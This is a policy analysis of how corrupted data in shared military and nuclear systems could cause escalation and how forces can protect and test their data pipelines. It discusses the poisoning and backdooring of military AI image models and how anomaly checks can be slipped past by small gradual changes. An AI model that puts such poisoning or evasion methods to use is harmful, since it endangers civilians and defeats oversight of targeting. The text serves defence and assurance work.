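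Precautions against sabotage can create new dangers. A state might remove the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons in case hackers use them to prevent an authorised launch. It might also let lower commanders launch without orders from the capital, as some teams did in Schneider and colleagues' wargame. Those commanders could then mistake a local communications failure for the attack they had been told to answer.

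Historical evidence supports parts of this route but not its violent ending. When the Soviet Union discovered that the United States was tracking its submarines, it made them quieter. Warsaw Pact officials, quoted by Lindsay, said that CANOPY WING "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines", but the known response was at most to fix the weakness in the strategic nuclear forces. Both discoveries came in peacetime, when there was time for repairs. A third case shows how spying can be mistaken for attack. In 2012 all of Syria lost its internet connection, reportedly because an American espionage operation had gone wrong, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Syria had no nuclear weapons, so this case cannot test the rest of the argument.

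### Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces

Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a condition scholars call entanglement. A state that attacks such a system to win a conventional battle also damages its rival's ability to detect or answer a nuclear attack. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) among the most important works on entanglement.

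Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, identifies three ways attacks on data could lead to nuclear war. The first is crisis instability, in which the victim fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them. The second is what he calls misinterpreted warning, in which the victim reads a strike on its early-warning system as preparation for a nuclear attack. The third, which he calls the damage-limitation window, arises because the United States plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons in a war to reduce the harm it would suffer. Leaders who are about to lose the data they need for such an operation might act before the chance disappears. Acton stresses that the operation would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but leaders might not fully understand this.

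Corrupting data could raise the same fears as a missile. Suppose Russia altered US satellite data to hide a volley of conventional missiles. If American officers discovered the change, they would know that someone could also hide nuclear missiles from the same satellites, but they could not tell from the altered data whether the intruder intended to do so. Malicious software could also spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Stuxnet spread beyond its target, although its built-in limits almost certainly reduced the damage.

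This route has become more likely. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) cites better conventional and cyber weapons, greater reliance on shared systems, and military doctrines that envision attacks on those systems. The United States also cut some of its backup nuclear communications after the Cold War to save money. New weapons can extend the problem to systems that conventional forces once ignored. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing means of detecting the launch of long-range gliding missiles, so if the United States deploys such missiles with conventional warheads, it will have a reason to attack Russian warning satellites in a conventional war.

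This evidence is about technology and plans. No conventional war between the United States and either Russia or China has shown how leaders would react if a shared system failed.

### Restraint that looks like an attack

Corruption can also make a rival's restraint look like an attack, which raises m in the earlier model. A rival has little reason to cause this deliberately, since it would suffer the mistaken strike, but it could do so as a side effect. Suppose China poisons a US image model so that it labels ordinary trucks as missile launchers, hoping that American forces will waste munitions on them in a war. If the same model watches Chinese roads during an earlier crisis, it may identify routine traffic as launchers leaving their bases.

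Discovering an attempt to hide missiles could have a similar effect. A defender that thinks its sensors have been missing attacks may make its warning software more sensitive and so cause more false alarms, as in the earlier example.

Acton warns that one side in a crisis could blame its opponent for an intrusion by somebody else. A third party might cause this mistake on purpose. No one has yet proven who created the false warship tracks off Crimea, for example.

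The early steps of this route have the clearest historical support. In both the bomber alerts of 1980 and the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, false data from accidental errors led to military preparations. These cases don't show how often such preparations would lead to war, or whether a saboteur could reliably produce the same result.

### Chinese and Russian views

The Carnegie Endowment had teams from Russia and China examine entanglement because nearly all participants in the debate had been American. Russian and Chinese perceptions matter more than the actual strength of US cyber forces, because a government that believes its command system is compromised may act on that belief.

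Acton cites the scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found that Chinese analysts were acutely aware that the country's nuclear command system might be vulnerable, particularly to cyber intrusion. In 2019 he also wrote that China appeared to be considering a policy of launching its missiles once it detected an attack, perhaps only during crises. Such a policy makes warning data far more important, because the state must trust its sensors and cannot wait to check whether warheads arrived, as it could if it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later.

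Russian experts in the sources Acton reviewed disagreed about the cyber threat to nuclear command systems. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, thought that isolated and heavily protected systems were probably safe. Another said cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous non-nuclear threat because they might paralyse the whole system. Reports that Russia has created cyber-defence units for its nuclear forces suggest that its military takes the threat seriously.

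China's commercial intelligence firms illustrate the weaknesses in conventional data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes MizarVision, a company that uses AI to find US ships and aircraft in satellite images and other data, apparently from both Chinese and Western sources. A person familiar with its platform said it had no real-time access to American imagery, and the American supplier Vantor limits requests for images of areas where US and allied forces are operating. Such a firm depends on data that foreign companies can withhold. If it relies on ship-position broadcasts, as it appears to, others can also falsify some of its data.

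MizarVision's posts show rivals that Chinese firms can find US forces, but the company does not disclose its sources. The United States took a similar approach with stealth. Officials and analysts disagree about how much these firms can do. The US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, seems to have surprised China, although MizarVision later claimed to have tracked the build-up months in advance. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that publicity about tracking US aircraft is partly a response to pressure on Chinese intelligence after that failure.

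### Deterring attacks on data

CSIS calls for a US policy that deters attacks on data as well as on people. Deterring attacks on data by threatening punishment is difficult because the victim must first notice the attack and then identify the attacker. If a defender finds corruption 30 percent of the time and can name the culprit in half of those cases, the attacker faces punishment only 15 percent of the time. To deter the attack, the punishment must do the attacker harm worth more than six times what it hoped to gain. That pushes governments toward threats that seem disproportionate to the offence, and rivals may not believe them.

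The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks rivals may dismiss it as bluster, although milder language might usefully warn them of the danger.

It is also unclear how much harm should trigger a response. In the Atlantic Council workshop, participants ranked possible responses to an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. Most saw a nuclear electromagnetic pulse attack as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable. The researchers concluded that the target, physical damage and casualties affect escalation more than whether a weapon uses AI.

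That conclusion is harder to apply to corrupted data, which may do no visible damage until the victim acts on them. If poisoned data lead a US aircraft to bomb a hospital, the casualties are real, but an American crew dropped the bomb. The attacker can deny involvement, and evidence of the poisoning may take months to find.

Legal rules do not settle the question either. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* supports treating some data as a lawful target, such as a digital weapons log whose loss would affect a weapon system. A civilian database that an enemy uses to find soldiers and their families is a harder case. Corrupting it might protect those people, but it would also harm civilians who rely on it for ordinary purposes.

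### Confidence-building measures

Rivals can reduce some of these dangers without a treaty by using confidence-building measures, which make states' behaviour more predictable. Examples are crisis hotlines and invitations to observe military exercises. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports proposals from a workshop with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The proposals included hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of models, records of where content came from, joint exercises, and sharing data sets and tests.

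The disclosure problem affects some of these proposals more than others. A joint exercise about a corrupted warning can use invented systems and reveal little. Sharing a real military data set could show a rival which vehicles are rare in it and therefore easiest to mislabel. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states resist agreements requiring much transparency about their capabilities. They suggest sharing safety research but not work that improves performance. Military data tests do not always fit this distinction, because a rival could use a list of the cases a model fails on to fool it.

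Incident reports can expose a weakness in the short term. If Washington had told Beijing about the nearly boarded ship, it would have confirmed that US forces could mistake an innocent vessel for a threat. But China learned of the incident from the press anyway, and an official account could have explained which check stopped the operation and what had changed since. A hotline could also let a government ask about a suspicious signal before reacting, though the other side would need to support its answer with evidence, such as a fact that an independent sensor could confirm.

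Acton proposes a norm against any cyber interference with command systems, but admits it would be very hard to define and implement. Lindsay is more pessimistic about cyber arms control because hidden operations depend on deception, and a promise not to deceive is easy to break secretly. Spying on nuclear forces can also reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack, so both sides would have to give up something useful under such a norm.

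Acton thinks unilateral measures are more promising while relations are poor. He suggests making a senior official responsible for considering inadvertent escalation in war plans and purchases. Before anyone approves an intrusion, that official could ask whether the target also supports nuclear warning and what the rival would conclude if it discovered the intrusion. A government can require this review without revealing anything about its own data or trusting its rival's promises.

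## Protecting and testing a military data pipeline

A government can protect its own data without its rivals' agreement. Safeguards range from digital signatures on sensor data to spare copies of whole databases. Each stops only some errors, so a force needs several, and a way to measure the errors that still get through.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature protects data on the way from a sensor or an author to the database. The sender's software reduces the file to a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with a secret key. The recipient recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changed a coordinate on the way, the check fails.

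A valid digital signature shows which key signed a report and that the report has not changed since, but not that the report is true. Suppose an officer signs a report of four missile launchers that are actually plywood decoys. Headquarters would find the signature valid even though the report is false. The check would also pass if the officer had lied or a thief had used the officer's key. An enemy could also copy a true report and resend it a month later, after the launchers had left, and it would pass unless headquarters also checked a date or serial number inside the signed text.

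Suppose an enemy alters four of 100 reports in transit and another six were false when written. Signature checks remove the four altered reports, but six of the remaining 96 are still false, and users may read them less carefully because they are marked "verified".

The fullest official advice on these methods is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that owners sign their original data and that anyone who revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, but warns that they cannot by themselves show whether the content is "true".

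### Provenance records and access control

The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger for stored data. Software adds a line for every change, and nobody can erase an earlier line without leaving a trace. An analyst can use the ledger to discover that two reports that agree came from the same image, or to find every product that drew on a bad source.

A ledger cannot show that the original observation was wrong, or trace a fact that someone reads on one screen and types into another system. It also lists only the evidence that somebody used. If an analyst notes in a separate tool that a site has changed, for example, even a perfect history of the site's record will omit the remark.

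Access control limits who can read or change a record. This narrows the list of suspects after an unauthorised change, but it does not stop an authorised person from making a mistake or a malicious edit. The Pentagon's push to share data more widely need not weaken this protection if many people can read a record but only a few can change it. For no-strike entries, the system could require a second person to approve each change.

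AI models need similar controls. An official at US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said the command was working on a registry of its AI models and a way to track who has access to them, according to GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*.

### Expiry dates

A record that was true when someone filed it can pass all these checks and still mislead. To catch it, a database can give each record an expiry date, after which software flags it for review. The right date depends on how quickly the thing changes. If h is the chance that a record becomes false in any one period, the chance that it is still true after t periods is

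(1 − h)ᵗ

If one building in 50 changes its use each year, a record of a building's use stays at least 95 percent likely to be true for about two and a half years. If a mobile launcher has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any hour, the probability that it is still at its recorded position falls below 95 percent after half an hour. Expiry dates based on these rates do not catch records that were false from the start or sites that changed the day after a review.

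They also create a lot of work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* describes an effort, begun in 2017, to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. The critical information took more than a year to update. Reviewing each record in a database of 100,000 buildings every two and a half years would require about 110 reviews a day. An office that managed 60 would add about 18,000 expired records to its backlog each year. Users who see warnings everywhere learn to ignore them, so it makes sense to review records in current war plans first.

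A warning also has little value if users can dismiss it easily. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports, citing CNN's sources, that Pentagon systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated before the 2026 war, but commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. A stricter system would keep an expired record off the strike list unless a named officer entered a reason for using it. A hurried commander could still override the block, but investigators would later know how often this happened. The system should also require each review of an expired record to cite new evidence. Otherwise, staff could clear the backlog just by changing the dates.

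### Independent sources and anomaly detection

A cross-check compares a record with a source that is unlikely to share its errors. The Los Angeles Times reports that some targeting experts favour having software compare target lists with public sites such as Google Maps and send any disagreement to an analyst. This could catch a school listed as a naval facility, but it would miss a school that the public map also omits. A rival could also mark its headquarters as a clinic on a map that accepts outside edits. If the software only asks an analyst to look again, the false label would delay a strike on the headquarters but not permanently protect it.

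Anomaly detection needs no second source. Software learns the normal patterns in the data and flags departures from them, such as a ship that jumps 300 kilometres or a thousand coordinates that change overnight. Gradual changes are harder to detect. If the software flags any fixed site whose coordinates move more than 50 metres in a day, an intruder can shift them by 10 metres a day and put them 300 metres off in a month. Comparing each position with a month-old copy would reveal the shift. Neither check would detect a long-standing error, because the recorded position does not change.

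The US military has reportedly added both kinds of check to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg in September 2026, says US Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike on the girls' school in Minab. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its review of planned targets before a strike.

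These changes address outdated records, but a false entry that Maven flags can still mislead users of other systems unless someone also corrects it in the database they share. According to the same account, Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets, so a flagged target presumably stays on the list until a person acts. The new checks may also repeat a mistake if the same image model helps propose a target and then review it. The military has not published how many errors the new functions have found or missed.

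### Labels on AI-written reports

A useful label on a report like the one about the Chinese ship would name the model and its version, the records the model used, and the person who checked the result against those records. Staff could use these labels with a registry like Strategic Command's to find every report written with the help of a faulty model.

AI-use labels depend on authors to declare how they used AI, and a reader who copies a paragraph into a new document may leave the label behind. Labels also don't address errors that people make without AI. If nearly every report carries a label because analysts use AI to fix grammar, readers will stop noticing it. The label should therefore show whether AI supplied a fact or only edited the wording.

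### Returning to an earlier copy

When the other safeguards fail, a force needs a copy of its data that the attacker could not reach and that is older than the corruption. If an intruder began corrupting data 40 days ago and the office keeps only 30 days of copies, none of them is clean. Restoring an older copy removes the false entries but also loses the genuine updates made since. An append-only ledger reduces this loss because staff can remove one source's entries and keep the rest. The NSA guidance accepts that owners may sometimes need to delete old material that is no longer relevant, but such deletions make this kind of repair harder.

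The same approach works for AI models if the force keeps the previous version ready to run. It also works for communications. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, Strategic Command's chief information officer, told GovCIO Media's audience at an intelligence conference that commands cannot develop backup communications plans "in the middle of a crisis".

The ability to recover also strengthens deterrence. In the earlier example, the rival has a reason to attack once its backdoor has about a 19 percent chance of working. If the defender can detect the backdoor's effects and switch to a clean system in time in half of all cases, that threshold rises to about 38 percent. Recovery is easier to advertise than most safeguards, because a defender can hold a public exercise in which it loses and restores a database without revealing where its data are weak.

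### How to measure reliability

A force that wants to know whether its safeguards work can track five measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a good figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Age of records | Share past their expiry date, with a separate count for current war plans | Dates that someone renewed without new evidence |
| Complete provenance | Share that staff can trace to a sensor or an identified source | Many well-documented records that rest on one source |
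| Error rate | Share of a random sample that a direct check finds wrong, by region and target type | Types too rare to appear in the sample |
| Calibration | Whether claims with an 80 percent score prove true about 80 percent of the time | Scores that hold in peacetime and fail in war |
| Time to detect and recover | Time from the first false entry to discovery, and from discovery to a clean system | Corruption that nobody has found |

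Averages can hide the records most likely to cause harm. If 90 records are a week old and ten are ten years old, their average age is only about a year. An overall error rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose 200 of 10,000 building records are wrong, or 2 percent, and 150 of those errors are among 500 former military buildings. The error rate is then 30 percent for former military buildings and about half a percent for all others. A commander planning to strike former barracks needs the 30 percent figure.

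Testers should measure how well a system's scores separate launchers from other vehicles, as well as how well the scores are calibrated. In an area where 1 percent of vehicles are launchers, a system that gives every vehicle a 1 percent chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones are launchers.

The longer an error goes undetected, the more decisions it can affect. The war with Iran reportedly involved about 340 targets a day. At that pace, false data that went unnoticed for three days could have affected about 1,000 targeting decisions if all of them had used the same source.

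The hardest part of testing the database is finding out what is true. Analysts often cannot visit a building in a rival's territory, and the evidence they collect after strikes covers only the places the force chose to hit, so a headquarters wrongly listed as a warehouse may never receive that scrutiny. Testers can partly correct for this by taking a random sample of records and having a new analyst, who has not seen the old label, assess each one using fresh imagery.

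Public error rates would also help settle whether Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence for either claim. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the same investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, examines early military AI in Somalia and finds that civilian harm increased. An increase after a system arrives does not prove that the system caused it, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may change at the same time. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection, which outsiders could also judge if they had error rates by type of target.

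### A test with planted errors

Testers can measure how well a pipeline catches errors by planting some. They might change coordinates, relabel a clinic as a barracks, or add a false report, then count how many of these errors the staff and software find during normal work. They should use a separate copy of the system to keep planted errors off live displays, which NORAD's test data reached in 1979.

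Suppose the pipeline catches a share p of such errors, and each catch is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all of n planted errors is

pⁿ

A pipeline that catches 95 percent of errors has a 4.8 percent chance of catching all 59 errors planted in a test. A less reliable pipeline has a smaller chance, so a perfect score supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the pipeline catches at least 95 percent of errors. With 58 planted errors, the chance would be 5.1 percent, which is just too high. To support a claim of 99 percent at the same confidence, the pipeline must catch all of 299 planted errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is slightly below 0.05. If the pipeline misses one error, the testers would need 93 planted errors to support the 95 percent claim.

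The exercise can also give a rough count of genuine errors. Suppose reviewers find 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80 percent, and also find 40 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the data held about 50 and about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, since testers tend to invent errors that are easier to spot than those that survived earlier reviews.

The 95 percent figure applies only to errors drawn in the same way as the planted ones. That may be a fair assumption for typing mistakes and outdated entries, but it fails against a rival, who will look for the errors the pipeline catches least often. For example, a pipeline might have these catch rates.

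| Kind of error | Share of planted errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates outside the named town | 50% | 100% |
| Record past its expiry date | 30% | 99% |
| Two sources that disagree | 17% | 95% |
| Signed false report that fits the existing record | 3% | 10% |

Overall, this pipeline catches 96 percent of planted errors. It has about a one-in-ten chance of catching all 59 errors planted in a test. If it does, the testers could truthfully claim that it catches at least 95 percent of planted errors. But a rival who sends only signed false reports that fit the existing record will succeed nine times out of ten.

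Testers can narrow this gap by planting 59 errors of each kind. Twenty kinds would take a manageable 1,180 errors, but the test would still leave out any kind that nobody thought of. Armed forces therefore also use red teams, specialists who study a system as an attacker would and search for what it misses. A red team that gets a false report through proves that a weakness exists, but failing to do so does not rule one out, because the team has limited time, while a rival may have years and an informant inside.

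### Guidance, law and programmes

Much of the official advice on these safeguards is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the NSA guidance on 22 May 2025 and "encouraged" owners of national security systems to review it. Under the guidance, data users should strongly consider requiring suppliers of models and data sets to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify a model that had an undiscovered backdoor.

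Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the department to secure AI models and the data used to train them, according to Finch, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*. Finch works for the technology firm Everfox and argues for security products that check data as they move between networks. He wants the Pentagon to apply "zero trust" to CJADC2, its programme to connect sensors and forces across all the services in a single network. Zero trust means treating all data and users as untrusted until they pass a check. Such checks could stop malicious files and unauthorised users, but they would not catch an outdated target record from an official database.

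The Los Angeles Times reports that the Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that the military's official database for targeting, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s, had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its planned replacement is years behind schedule, and targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. The doctrine also calls for the whole targeting enterprise to share standard data instead of relying on local databases, but acknowledges that no single interoperable solution exists. Target vetting, an extra check on the intelligence behind a target list, remains optional under the doctrine.

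DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created the SABER programme to address the security of AI on the battlefield. According to a description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, researchers typically test attacks on AI in far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. The printed decals described earlier illustrate the problem. SABER is a research effort, so it does not require units to test the systems they already have.

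Two presidential directives from June 2026 also leave gaps. Under an executive order of 2 June, the NSA decides which advanced models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can submit them for independent government review before release but do not have to, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed a few days later, gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust and controllable, but did not name an office to do the work or direct money to it.

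NATO declared its version of Maven fully ready in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, which relays a Reuters report. Germany and France have not adopted the system for their national forces. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it in April, saying it was unthinkable for a private company's staff to have access to a national military database. Palantir replies that its customers have full operational control, that the system can run without its employees, and that neither the company nor the US government can switch it off remotely. Germany's objection is about access and dependence, but separate national systems could also help the alliance catch errors, provided they do not all rely on the same American data.

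### Speed against checking

The Department of War's strategy of January 2026 makes the strongest official case for speed. It argues that AI models improve so quickly that forces should not use versions that are months or years old. It directs the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for deployment within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers". In a speech about the strategy, Secretary Hegseth said such barriers were now "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

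There are good reasons to deploy quickly. Delay leaves forces with a worse model, and operators may find faults that a laboratory never would. The strategy also requires modular designs, which should make it easier to remove a bad component as well as to install a new one. Kane and Chaudhry want much more evaluation, but they agree that removing many barriers was overdue. They add that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely does not suit models that change constantly.

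They object that the department removed barriers to deploying AI models without building the means to evaluate them. It let more companies supply models to its most secret networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models probably do better, but the range shows how much reliability can vary between models and tasks. They also warn that hasty testing can slow adoption, because operators bypass systems they do not trust. They write that by August 2026 the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

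Whether a headquarters should test a new model before adopting it depends on how quickly staff would find a fault, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the headquarters takes 1,000 answers a day from a model that is wrong 4 percent of the time. A new model would halve that rate, but it has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that makes half its answers wrong. A 60-day test would find the fault. Waiting for the test results in an average of 1,140 extra wrong answers, because the old model stays in use. Adopting the new model immediately results in an average of 1,380 extra wrong answers if the fault goes unnoticed for all 60 days, but only 230 if staff find it in ten days and return to the old model.

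Rapid adoption is therefore easier to defend for a force that can detect and reverse a fault quickly. The calculation also treats every wrong answer as equally harmful. Because staff can correct a supply memo but cannot undo a strike, the longer test is justified for a model that helps choose targets, even if it is not for one that drafts memos. The 60-day test may still miss a backdoor.

Thirty days may be enough for a serious test if the testers prepare in advance. Planting 299 errors of each of 20 kinds would produce 5,980 cases. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to judge each case, the work takes about 1,000 hours, or a month for six people. Writing the cases would take much longer, but testers could reuse most of them for the next model. The strategy does not require such a test, and the measures it does require (deployment speed, cycle time, use and mission impact) do not directly count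 errors in the data.

Recent changes have also moved staff and authority away from checking. Citing ProPublica, Straight Arrow News reports that the administration eliminated about 90 percent of the Pentagon's civilian-harm mission, and that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one before officials restored a few posts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions lacked funding. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a March 2026 memorandum moved all oversight of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting system, to the department's AI office. That office also sets the department's measures of deployment speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had previously handled Maven's imagery work, including its computer-vision models.

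The waiver board can set aside the department's own testing rules, but not the security provisions that Congress wrote into law. Those who want to keep a particular check from being waived therefore have a reason to ask Congress to put it in law. The board could make its waivers safer by attaching conditions, such as letting a unit skip a certification step only if it has practised returning to the previous model.

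Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. An audit would help most with recurring errors, because it could find other records with the same fault before anyone uses them. A complete pause during a war would be risky, since a rival that knew about the rule could place weapons beside schools to try to trigger it. Commanders could instead suspend only the type of record that failed, such as building records past their expiry date, and continue to use the rest while the auditors work.
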